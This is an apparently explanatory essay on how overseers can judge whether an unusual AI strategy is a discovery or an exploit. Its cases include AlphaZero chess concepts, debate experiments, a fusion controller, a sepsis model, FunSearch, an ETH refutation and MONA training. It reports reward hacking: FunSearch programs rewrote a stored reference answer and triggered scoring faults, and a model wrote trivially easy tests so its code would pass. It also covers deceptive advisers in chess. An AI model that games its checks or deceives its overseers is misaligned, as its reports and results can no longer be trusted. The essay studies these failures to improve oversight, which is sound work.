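where v is the list of weights, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the preferred and the rejected line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. (The inequality needs some margin in practice, because weights of zero would otherwise satisfy it.) Suppose a network had only three activations, which were 5, 2 and 0 on the preferred line and 1, 2 and 1 on the rejected one. A positive weight on the first is enough to separate the lines, so the method would set the other two weights to zero.

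This produces a large number of candidates. Many are familiar ideas, and others apply only to the position they came from, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

To test whether each candidate concept could be taught, the researchers collected other positions where the same weights favoured AlphaZero's preferred line, which they called the concept's "prototypes". As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. They also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because a useful concept should help the student more than random positions do. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

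To test for novelty, the researchers passed human grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activation in each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced the concept's weights more accurately than the human patterns did, regardless of the number of patterns used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates after both filters.

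The students were earlier versions of AlphaZero. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they matched AlphaZero's choices on unseen prototypes as often as a version that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of self-play training. But the test measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the students won more games. Because they were earlier versions of the same system, they were also well prepared to learn its later judgments, including any mistaken ones.

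The novelty filter has a similar limitation because it relies on AlphaZero's network to represent human games. That network trained on its own games and may simply represent them in more detail than human games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty to humans is partly subjective and that many of their concepts combine known ideas in unusual ways.

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes two further checks on the prototypes. The researchers had AlphaZero play positions out against itself to confirm its evaluations, and they removed positions that a tablebase covers. Endgames with so few pieces may make dull puzzles for a world champion, but they were the only positions where the researchers could have checked AlphaZero's answer against a proof.

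### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, in three phases:

1. They solved four puzzles per concept, without being told what the concept was.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. They solved about four new puzzles per concept.

According to Schut and colleagues' preprint, the players worked at home, with two hours for each round of solving puzzles and one hour for study. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, unless the reasoning behind it was wrong.

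| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

If we treat every puzzle as an independent trial, a change this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But much of the gain came from Grandmaster 1. Without that player, the total goes from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and a change that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

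The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because any whole-number changes that fit these results would give one of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, which is still suggestive but much less decisive. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

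The study had no control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, so the later ones were not systematically easier, but players could still have improved through practice alone. After an hour of studying AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might reject the natural move in every new puzzle and look for something odd, without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players of this calibre look for hidden ideas anyway and are therefore harder to prime, which is plausible but untested.

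They did have a suitable control for the student networks, some of which they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The results suggest that the worry is reasonable, because students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more even on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Some of what the prototypes taught was therefore general. The equivalent for people would be to teach a grandmaster one concept and test them on another. If the player improved just as much on the untaught concept, the cause would be practice or priming.

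### A bishop that goes the long way round

In one puzzle, nine moves into a game, a grandmaster developed White's bishop to a natural square facing the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where Black could chase it away by pushing a pawn at the edge of the board. In AlphaZero's main line, Black pushes the pawn and the bishop drops back to the grandmaster's square. White seems only to have given Black a free pawn move.

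Black then castles, which puts the king behind that pawn. Two moves later, Black moves a knight, uncovering a bishop's attack on White's queen. White takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up 9 points for 6. But the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king, and White has the better position. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

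Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, which most players would want to keep sheltered. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and described one of the ideas as "useful" but "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept roughly as improving the pieces and provoking weaknesses, which is true of a great many chess plans.

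The grandmasters generally admired the puzzles. They called ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. The preprint also records the objection that one of AlphaZero's choices was "practically a wrong move". AlphaZero learned to play well against itself, while a grandmaster has to find all the follow-up moves against a human opponent and a clock.

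### What a teachable concept proves

If people or networks can learn a concept from some positions and apply it to others, the concept is a regularity in how AlphaZero plays, rather than noise in one network or a memorised answer. Whether it is also a regularity in good chess depends on AlphaZero being right, because AlphaZero supplied the solutions for both teaching and testing. Judging professionals with the engines they had studied is circular in the same way.

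A search for teachable and novel concepts could select an error. KataGo, for example, tends to ignore threats to ring-shaped groups. An earlier version of KataGo could probably learn this habit from examples and apply it to new rings. The habit would also look novel compared with human games, because people defend their rings, so it might well pass the filters for both teachability and novelty. A professional who learned it would then score better on the final puzzles but play worse.

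AlphaZero is strong enough that most of its surprising choices are probably good, so a concept taken from it is likely to be good even before filtering, and the filters don't raise that likelihood much. It would help to have an engine with a handwritten evaluation or very different training check the puzzle solutions, or to see whether the grandmasters scored better when they played the positions out against strong opponents.

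Nobody seems to have repeated the study with other grandmasters or with Go professionals. Most follow-up work has studied the machines instead. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of preferred and rejected lines by separating a network's activations into many simpler features. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) applies the idea of machine-discovered patterns to both games.

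Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, suggest that such explanations may be hard to find. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the network's strength. An explanation in familiar terms may therefore leave out much of what makes the network play well.

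### Do reasons help ordinary players?

Controlled experiments are easier to run with players who aren't world champions. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) recruited 68 people who knew the rules of chess but were not experts, and excluded eight of them. It randomly assigned participants to four conditions. Some got move suggestions from a program, while others got the same kind of suggestion with a reason. On each of three days, they played three games without help, three with help, and three more without help, always against Stockfish. The games averaged only six moves. The paper reports that the reasons improved people's play.

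Random assignment controls for the effects of practice, since every group played the same number of games. With about 15 people per group, the estimates are still rough. The experiment also tested whether reasons help people play well when the advice is good, whereas an overseer doesn't know whether the advice is good.

The best move for an engine can be poor advice for a person. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) compared chess advice that recommended the strongest move with advice that accounted for how the person was likely to continue. When advice was rare, the second kind led to better results in simulations and in a human study, especially for weak and intermediate players. When advice was frequent, the strongest moves became more competitive because the adviser could also help with the moves that followed. A person's results with a strange move and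 an easier one therefore don't establish which move is better.

### Advisers who may be lying

Dharna and colleagues note that AI models can now explain their moves in English, which should make them easier to learn from. The same ability should also help them argue for a bad move. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed testing this by giving players an adviser who might be trying to make them lose. It notes that a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. A friendly adviser must therefore both find a strong move and convince the player of its good intentions, which is difficult when the strongest move looks strange.

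A small group of volunteers tried something similar in 2023. *Deception Chess* describes the first game. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's scale and played a computer that the organiser put at 1200–1300. Three advisers, rated up to about 1600, discussed each move with Alex online. One was honest and two wanted Alex to lose, but Alex didn't know which was which.

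Alex won, but finished the game 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. This liar had given mostly good advice to earn trust and betray it later, but the computer's position collapsed before he could. On move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move, and the liar made up a warning that the queen would get trapped. Alex believed him and played something else. The engine showed afterwards that the queen really could have been trapped, so the liar had saved Alex from a serious mistake.

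Near the end, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position. Everyone was suspicious of the sacrifice, and Alex rejected it. The adviser later wondered whether he should have kept quiet about moves that looked suspicious, even when he thought they were right. An AI that learned to keep quiet about such moves would hide its best discoveries from its overseer.

Alex tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. That probably helped, but Alex also avoided anything that seemed risky. Avoiding risk is sensible when advisers may be lying, but it would have ruled out most of the AI strategies that experts later adopted.

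In the second game, a beginner had three advisers rated about 1900 and lost. His decisive mistake was a capture that one liar recommended and the honest adviser called a horrible blunder. He was running out of time and made the capture anyway. He said afterwards that he was sure the adviser who recommended it had been lying, though he may have decided this only after the blunder. He hadn't understood that there were two liars, and he sometimes misread the chess notation. The advisers could rarely discuss lines more than a move or two deep with him, so they argued from general principles, which the liars could do as well as the honest adviser.

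The organiser never arranged a third game. One win and one loss are too few to estimate how often people recognise bad advice, but the games did show some ways they can misjudge advice.

### Arguing both sides of a chess position

In *AI debate*, an informal test from the same period, one person wrote the arguments of both a truthful and a deceptive AI. In the first position, the two AIs recommended different moves and criticised each other's analysis in writing. All three people who replied with a choice picked the deceptive AI's move. One of them had a US rating of 2100 and was a stronger player than the author. The two moves were fairly close in strength, so the test was hard and the mistake was not very serious.

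One of the three at first trusted the truthful AI, then lost confidence because it supported its move with a line too long to follow. The AI had also missed the best continuation, which this person had spotted. Someone who could follow only the first few moves would struggle to tell an honest argument with a gap in it from a dishonest one.

In a second position, people could question the AIs, but the AIs did not respond to each other. One person asked several good questions, became 75% confident in the deceptive AI, and chose its move. By an engine's evaluation, the truthful AI's move left White about two pawns ahead, while the deceptive AI's move left White about two pawns behind. The deceptive AI had dismissed Black's strongest reply at the outset, and the questioner never asked the truthful AI about it. After checking with an engine, the questioner doubted they would ever have found the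 problem in a real game.

Researchers have since studied such formats more carefully, mostly using reading passages. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a text that they couldn't read, with help from people who could. Judges were right 74% of the time with a single "consultant", who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 84% of the time with two debaters on opposite sides. According to the participants' notes, part of the difficulty with a consultant was that if a judge asked for evidence on the other side, a dishonest consultant could say that the text contained none.

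*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an intermediate format called double consultancy, in which the judge hears both sides but neither side sees the other's case. The difference in judge accuracy between this format and debate measures how much refutation helps. The second chess position was close to a double consultancy, which may be why nobody challenged the deceptive AI's dismissal of Black's reply. The paper also reports that AI judges became more accurate when debaters had trained to win debates, but not when consultants had trained to persuade without an opponent.

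The newest of these studies is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). If the main result, stated in the title, also holds for strategy, an overseer should be careful about using a weaker AI as the judge.

Debate may not carry over easily from texts to chess. A debater about a text can quote the sentence that settles the question, and the judge needs no special skill to read it. In chess, the nearest equivalent is a concrete line of play, which the judge must be able to evaluate. The chess tests suggest that some people can't do this beyond about three moves, and AlphaZero's sacrifices often take much longer than that to produce an advantage.

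### When a convincing explanation is evidence

An explanation that convinces an expert is evidence for a strategy only if a bad strategy would have been harder to explain convincingly. The chess tests are too small to measure that difference in difficulty, but they suggest that a bad move can be easy to defend when the adviser is a stronger player than the judge and is trying to persuade.

AlphaZero didn't choose its continuations to persuade anyone, so the grandmasters had less reason to worry about manipulation. Their admiration still doesn't rule out a mistake, since they were looking at the same calculations that led AlphaZero to its move.

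An explanation is more useful when it can be checked without relying on whoever gave it. The explanation for the bishop's detour is that the queen sacrifice works only if Black's pawn has advanced one square. Anyone can test this by giving the positions with and without that advance to a different kind of engine, or by having strong players try to defend Black's side in both. If White does equally well in both positions, the explanation is wrong, even if the grandmasters liked it.

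## Cases outside games, where the objective is only a proxy

A chess player who doubts an explanation can set up the position again and try the other move. Doctors can't return a patient to an earlier state to try a different treatment, and physicists avoid testing control strategies that might damage their reactor. Success is also harder to define outside games. The quantity an AI maximises is usually a *proxy objective*, which only stands in for what people want.

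### A plasma held by the wrong coils

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse, with magnetic fields. The plasma is unstable, so a control system has to keep adjusting the currents in the surrounding coils. According to *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), engineers traditionally add one feedback loop after another, for the plasma's current, shape and position. A standard type of loop, the PID controller, sets its correction u from the error e, the gap between the measured and the desired value:

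u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt).

The three terms respond to how large the error is, how long it has persisted and how fast it is changing. Engineers spend years choosing the constants and deciding which coils each loop should use.

In work published in 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne replaced these loops with a single neural network. It was trained with reinforcement learning in a simulator, then used magnetic measurements from a real tokamak to command all 19 of its control coils. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the physicists had doubted it could be done. They were in awe when the first successful controller kept a plasma stable for two seconds.

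The controller had stabilised the plasma with coils meant for another purpose. No engineer would have done this, because it put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that it was a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break something. The team retrained the controller with no access to those coils, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

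The run on the real tokamak was a good check on the simulator. A strategy that relied on a fault in the simulated physics, like the robot that slid along with its legs hooked together, would probably have failed there. But the run tested whether the plasma stayed stable, which the controller's reward already covered. If the strain were going to crack a support after 300 runs, the first run would still look successful. The physicists spotted the problem because they looked at how the controller had held the plasma and knew what each coil was for.

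The strategy was an exploit on that tokamak, because the physicists also wanted the machine to survive. The finding that these coils could stabilise the plasma was still real, and a laboratory with sturdier mountings might be able to use it.

The team could instead have subtracted a penalty for strain from the reward. A controller trained that way could still use the coils in an emergency, but the team would have had to model the strain and decide how much to accept for a stable plasma. Removing the coils avoids both tasks, but it also rules out any harmless use of them.

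Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers tend to leave out constraints that experts find too obvious to mention. Asking experts for a complete list probably won't solve this, since few people think of a rule that nobody has ever been tempted to break. Experts can more easily recognise a breach in a concrete proposal, so an overseer should show them the strategy itself, preferably before running it.

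Experts had also objected to Move 37 because it gave away territory. But AlphaGo's evaluation already accounted for territory, and AlphaGo was better than the experts at judging whether the trade was worthwhile. The fusion controller, by contrast, had no information about mechanical strain. An expert's objection deserves much more weight when it concerns something the AI could not have considered.

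Learned controllers have since spread to other machines, including DIII-D, the American tokamak studied in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025).

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat the low pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. International guidelines in 2018 called for at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, and for vasopressors if the pressure stayed too low. Beyond that, doctors largely used their own judgement to balance the two.

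Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, trained a system to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. They used the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston, divided into four-hour periods. They sorted the patients' measurements into 750 typical conditions, or states, and the treatments into 25 actions, each pairing one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The system calculated which action in each state had the best expected outcome.

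On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that its policy would have saved more patients. In a second database of about 79,000 admissions to other American hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its advice.

No patient had received treatment on the AI's recommendation. The estimate came from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to predict the results of another. A common method gives each patient a weight,

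w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / μ(a₂|s₂)] × …,

where μ(a|s) is the probability that doctors chose action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the outcomes R,

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If doctors gave a dose a quarter of the time and the new policy would always give it, that decision multiplies the patient's weight by 4. If the new policy would never give it, the weight is zero, because this patient's outcome is no evidence about the new policy.

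#### Why unusual policies can look too good

A patient's record counts for much only if the doctors made nearly the same decisions as the AI throughout. Suppose they agreed with it 70% of the time in each four-hour period. Over three days there are 18 periods, and the chance of agreeing in all of them is 0.7¹⁸, or about 0.16%. That leaves some 28 patients out of 17,000. With 50% agreement, there would probably be none. Researchers usually make the policy slightly random so that no weight is exactly zero, but most weights are still tiny. The *effective sample size* shows how few patients matter:

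n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The further a policy departs from medical practice, the fewer patients there are to judge it by. If ten of 1,000 patients have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 12.

A small sample makes an estimate noisy, and choosing the model with the highest estimate favors models that scored well by chance. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. Using the lower limit was a sensible precaution, although the best of 500 will still tend to look better than it is. Testing on other hospitals' patients helps, because chance patterns in the Boston records shouldn't carry over.

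It doesn't help with *confounding*, which arises when doctors act on information missing from the AI's data. In an invented example, half of 2,000 patients are severely ill. Treatment cuts mortality among the severe cases from 50% to 40%, while 10% of the mild cases die with or without it. Doctors can tell who is severely ill and mostly treat those patients.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
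| Severe | 360 of 900 die | 50 of 100 die |
| Mild | 10 of 100 die | 90 of 900 die |
| All | 37% die | 14% die |

If the records don't distinguish severe from mild cases, off-policy evaluation will predict 14% mortality if nobody is treated. The true figure would be 30%, which is worse than the doctors' 25.5%. Data from more patients would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

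The same example shows why low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI's advice is weak evidence. In it, patients whose treatment matched a policy of never treating anyone also did well, because most of them were never very ill. Komorowski and colleagues' data included 48 variables, so their patient states captured much of the difference in severity, but doctors at the bedside also see things that the database doesn't record.

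#### The critics and the later evidence

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (Jeter et al., 2019) examined what the system would have done for individual patients and questioned whether its advice made clinical sense. A policy's average dose can be reasonable even if it gives too much at one hour and too little at the next.

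Gottesman and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, recommended asking whether the AI had all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients the estimate effectively depended on, and whether the system would behave as intended with future patients. An overseer can often work out the effective number of patients from the weights each patient received in the estimate. It is harder to tell whether the AI lacked information the doctors used, because the records don't show what was left out.

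Some later work found constraints that the original objective had left out, as the physicists in Lausanne did. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, by Jia and colleagues (2020), points out that some of these systems choose a vasopressor dose from the patient's current state alone, so they may change it abruptly. Doctors change it gradually because sudden changes can harm the patient. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, by Festor, Komorowski and colleagues (2022), defines four hazardous situations. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than doctors in three of them, with no significant difference in the fourth. The team then changed the reward to discourage such recommendations and retrained the system, which became safer with no loss of estimated performance.

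Randomised trials avoid confounding because chance decides who gets which treatment. Two large ones have tested the general idea of giving less fluid. In the CLASSIC trial (2022), 42.3% of patients on restricted fluids died within 90 days, against 42.1% of those on standard care. In CLOVERS (2023), which combined restricted fluids with earlier vasopressors, the figures were 14.0% and 14.9%. Each trial had about 1,550 patients and could have missed a difference of around four percentage points.

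These results make it unlikely that shifting everyone from fluids to vasopressors saves many lives. They neither support nor refute the AI Clinician, which tailors its doses to each patient and might do better than a general rule.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., 2025) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning on hospital records. The system recommended starting a second vasopressor earlier, and in many more patients, than doctors did. Mortality was again lower when doctors had acted as the system advised, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients, but unrecorded differences could again explain the result.

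No randomised trial of the AI Clinician appears to have been published by late 2026. A trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. After eight years, no one has established whether the AI Clinician's strategy is a discovery or an exploit.

### FunSearch: a new record and an altered answer

In the cap-set problem, a cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three positions in each dimension. Lines may wrap around the edges. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knows the maximum. Mathematicians had built large cap sets by hand and by computer, usually from smaller pieces with a lot of symmetry.

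Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023. It searches for programs that construct large cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three on a line. A language model writes a short function that gives every grid point a priority, and a fixed program adds points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. An evaluator scores the resulting set by its size, and the language model writes variations on the best functions, which are scored in the same way. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

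A sceptic who knows nothing about FunSearch can check that no three of the 512 points form a line. Any two points determine exactly one third point that would complete a line with them, so a short program can compute that point for each of the 130,816 pairs and confirm that it isn't in the set.

People could also learn from the functions. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers noticed some high-scoring code treating positions four apart in the same way. They guessed that even larger sets with this symmetry existed, so they restricted the search to symmetric sets. As they had predicted, the search quickly found much larger building blocks for high-dimensional cap sets, which led to the biggest improvement in the general lower bound in 20 years.

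The same method also produced exploits. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, says that some programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or lists whose entries were all equal, which triggered special cases in the scoring. In the most striking case, the scoring code compared a program's output with a stored reference answer. The program found that answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

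The language model and the search procedure were searching for high scores in both the cap-set case and the altered-memory case. The results differ in whether they pass an independent check. A cap set contains everything needed to verify it, so a second computer can repeat the count from the rules alone. An output that matches an altered answer will fail when someone compares it with an untouched copy.

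An overseer can set up that comparison in advance by running the submitted program in one place and scoring its output in another, where the program can't write anything. This protects the reference answer, but a program could still return lists that trigger a fault in the scoring rule. Novikov thinks code is especially prone to reward hacking because a running program can interfere with its surroundings in so many ways.

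### A hypothesis that almost everyone assumed

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A or B or not C". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, and trying them all becomes infeasible well before n reaches 100. Faster methods had brought the number of steps down to about 1.307ⁿ, which is still exponential.

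In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that there is some c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Nobody had proved it, but by Anthropic's count more than 800 papers assume it or something stronger. In January 2026, *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”* called the strong version, which says roughly that brute force is unavoidable, "by now a well-accepted hypothesis".

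The reasons for believing such conjectures were not very strong. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published two-year-old notes on a similar conjecture about the 3SUM problem. That conjecture has also since been disproved. The notes record that many people had looked for a much faster algorithm without success, and then give a personal opinion. Chess experts who called an endgame drawn had similarly weak grounds.

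On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Gasarch, describes OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the running time is

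2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The hypothesis would require the exponent, divided by n, to stay above some fixed positive c. Here that ratio is log log n / √(log n), up to a constant, which shrinks very slowly towards zero. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant ignored, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶, and 0.06 when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Since the ratio eventually drops below any such c, the hypothesis is false.

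#### What the proof checker settles

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every logical step, so the most important check did not depend on the models. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) emphasises that other instances of the same models reviewed Anthropic's formal proof. That would be a serious weakness in an ordinary written argument, but here the reviewers could not have made Lean accept a false step.

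They could have missed a badly worded theorem. If the definition of a "step" accidentally allowed unlimited work in a single step, an algorithm could solve 3-SAT in one step, and Lean would confirm it. As with the flipped Lego block, the result would be a perfect score on the wrong specification. Anthropic acknowledges in its notes, which Novaknown quotes, that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." Anthropic kept the file with the statement short so that a person could read it.

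Several people have compared the formal statements with what the companies meant to prove. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though for a slightly slower algorithm than the one in the paper. The slower algorithm still refutes the hypothesis. Novaknown reports that both Lean proofs counted time on a theoretical model of a computer, while the papers used a more ordinary model. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, used Claude agents to build the missing connection between the two models. Toledo notes that whether the formal hypothesis matches the textbook one is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

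Claims about running time are particularly laborious to formalize. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a calculation that only combines a few simple operations on bit strings. Any theorist can see that it runs quickly, but proving this in Lean is very complicated. The steps people skip as obvious are also where a formal definition can go wrong unnoticed.

Simpler proofs are another way to check what the theorem means, because theorists who write their own proof have to state it in their own terms instead of relying on the AI's wording. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. A month later, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained proof in 18 pages. They used ChatGPT extensively, though the main ideas behind the constructions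 were their own. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis, so they are especially well placed to say what it meant.

#### What the theorem leaves open

This algorithm would not help a company that wanted a faster program for 3-SAT. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the version in the main theorem tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the method used by today's practical solvers. The chess tables that ignored the fifty-move rule had a similar limitation.

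Many papers had shown that if the hypothesis was true, some other problem must be hard. Those problems may still be hard, as Computational Complexity points out, but the papers no longer give a reason to think so. The new algorithm also brings no improvement for other famous problems, such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. An overseer who learns that experts were wrong about one assumption should therefore be careful about discarding everything they built on it.

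### How much of the goal could people write down?

| Case | What the score covered | What it left out | Check beyond the score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion controller | Control of the plasma | Strain on the machine | Physicists' knowledge of the coils | New strategy, but unacceptable |
| AI Clinician | Survival, estimated from old records | Doctors' unrecorded reasons | Trials of related treatments | Still open |
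| FunSearch, cap set | Size of a valid set | Nothing important | Recount from the rules | Discovery |
| FunSearch, altered memory | Match with a stored answer | Whether the answer was intact | An untouched copy | Exploit |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Proof of a formal statement | Whether it was the right statement | Readers and new proofs | Discovery |

The mathematical goals were the easiest to write down completely, and those cases ended in clear verdicts. But a clearer goal doesn't always make the decision easier. The AI Clinician's goal was clear: fewer patients should die. Most doctors would accept that as the main goal, but it was difficult to measure how many patients would die under a policy that nobody had followed. In the fusion case, it was easy to see that the plasma was stable, but the objective left out part of the goal.

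An objective that omits part of the goal needs a different remedy from one that is measured unreliably. If part of the goal is missing, an overseer should show the strategy to people who know the system and ask what it might damage. More test runs of the same kind won't help. If the goal is clear but the measurement is unreliable, experts can rule out dangerous advice, such as abrupt changes in dose, but only a trial can establish that the strange policy works better.

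Adding a missing constraint also doesn't prove that no others are missing. After the physicists objected to the coils, the team could remove them, but a retrained controller might have found another way to strain the machine. A proof usually leaves much less to human judgement. A theorist can let Lean check hundreds of pages of reasoning and concentrate on the definitions and the final statement.

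## Training methods for overseers who cannot judge the strategy

Companies train AI agents on many tasks that have no proof checker, and even an expert may be unable to tell whether a strange solution is sound. The overseer can still influence which strategies an AI learns. One method is to reward only plans that make sense to the overseer, which keeps the AI away from strategies nobody understands. Another is to let the AI search freely while a monitor, usually another AI, looks for cheating.

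### Rewarding plans instead of results

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an AI's choices to maximise its total reward,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A step that earns nothing by itself gets credit for any reward it leads to, even if nobody understands the connection.

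MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces this total with

r₀ + A₀.

A₀ is the overseer's approval of the current step, a prediction of how much it will help with the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because later rewards don't affect the training signal for the current step. The AI can still learn long plans, but only ones made up of steps whose long-term value the overseer can see.

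Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which would earn it alone. Suppose an AI earns nothing for moving a sensor, then 10 points for the false reading that follows. Ordinary training credits those 10 points to moving the sensor. Under MONA, that step earns only the overseer's approval, which will be low if moving the sensor doesn't look useful. The overseer doesn't need to realise that the move is the start of a hack.

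MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers instead of calculating them. It also removes only the incentive from later rewards, so an AI might still hack because of something it learned elsewhere in training.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was mainly the share of those tests it passed. The researchers trained the model ten times with each method on 649 problems. They then used better tests, which the model never saw, to check whether its programs worked.

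With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set whose answers were all the same, and then to write programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs did better on the hidden tests, so an overseer who compared only measured reward would have chosen the worse method. Both methods used the same rewards, but under MONA the reward for the program couldn't reinforce the choice of easy tests.

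The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can prevent this hack, but not how often the hack would arise in normal training.

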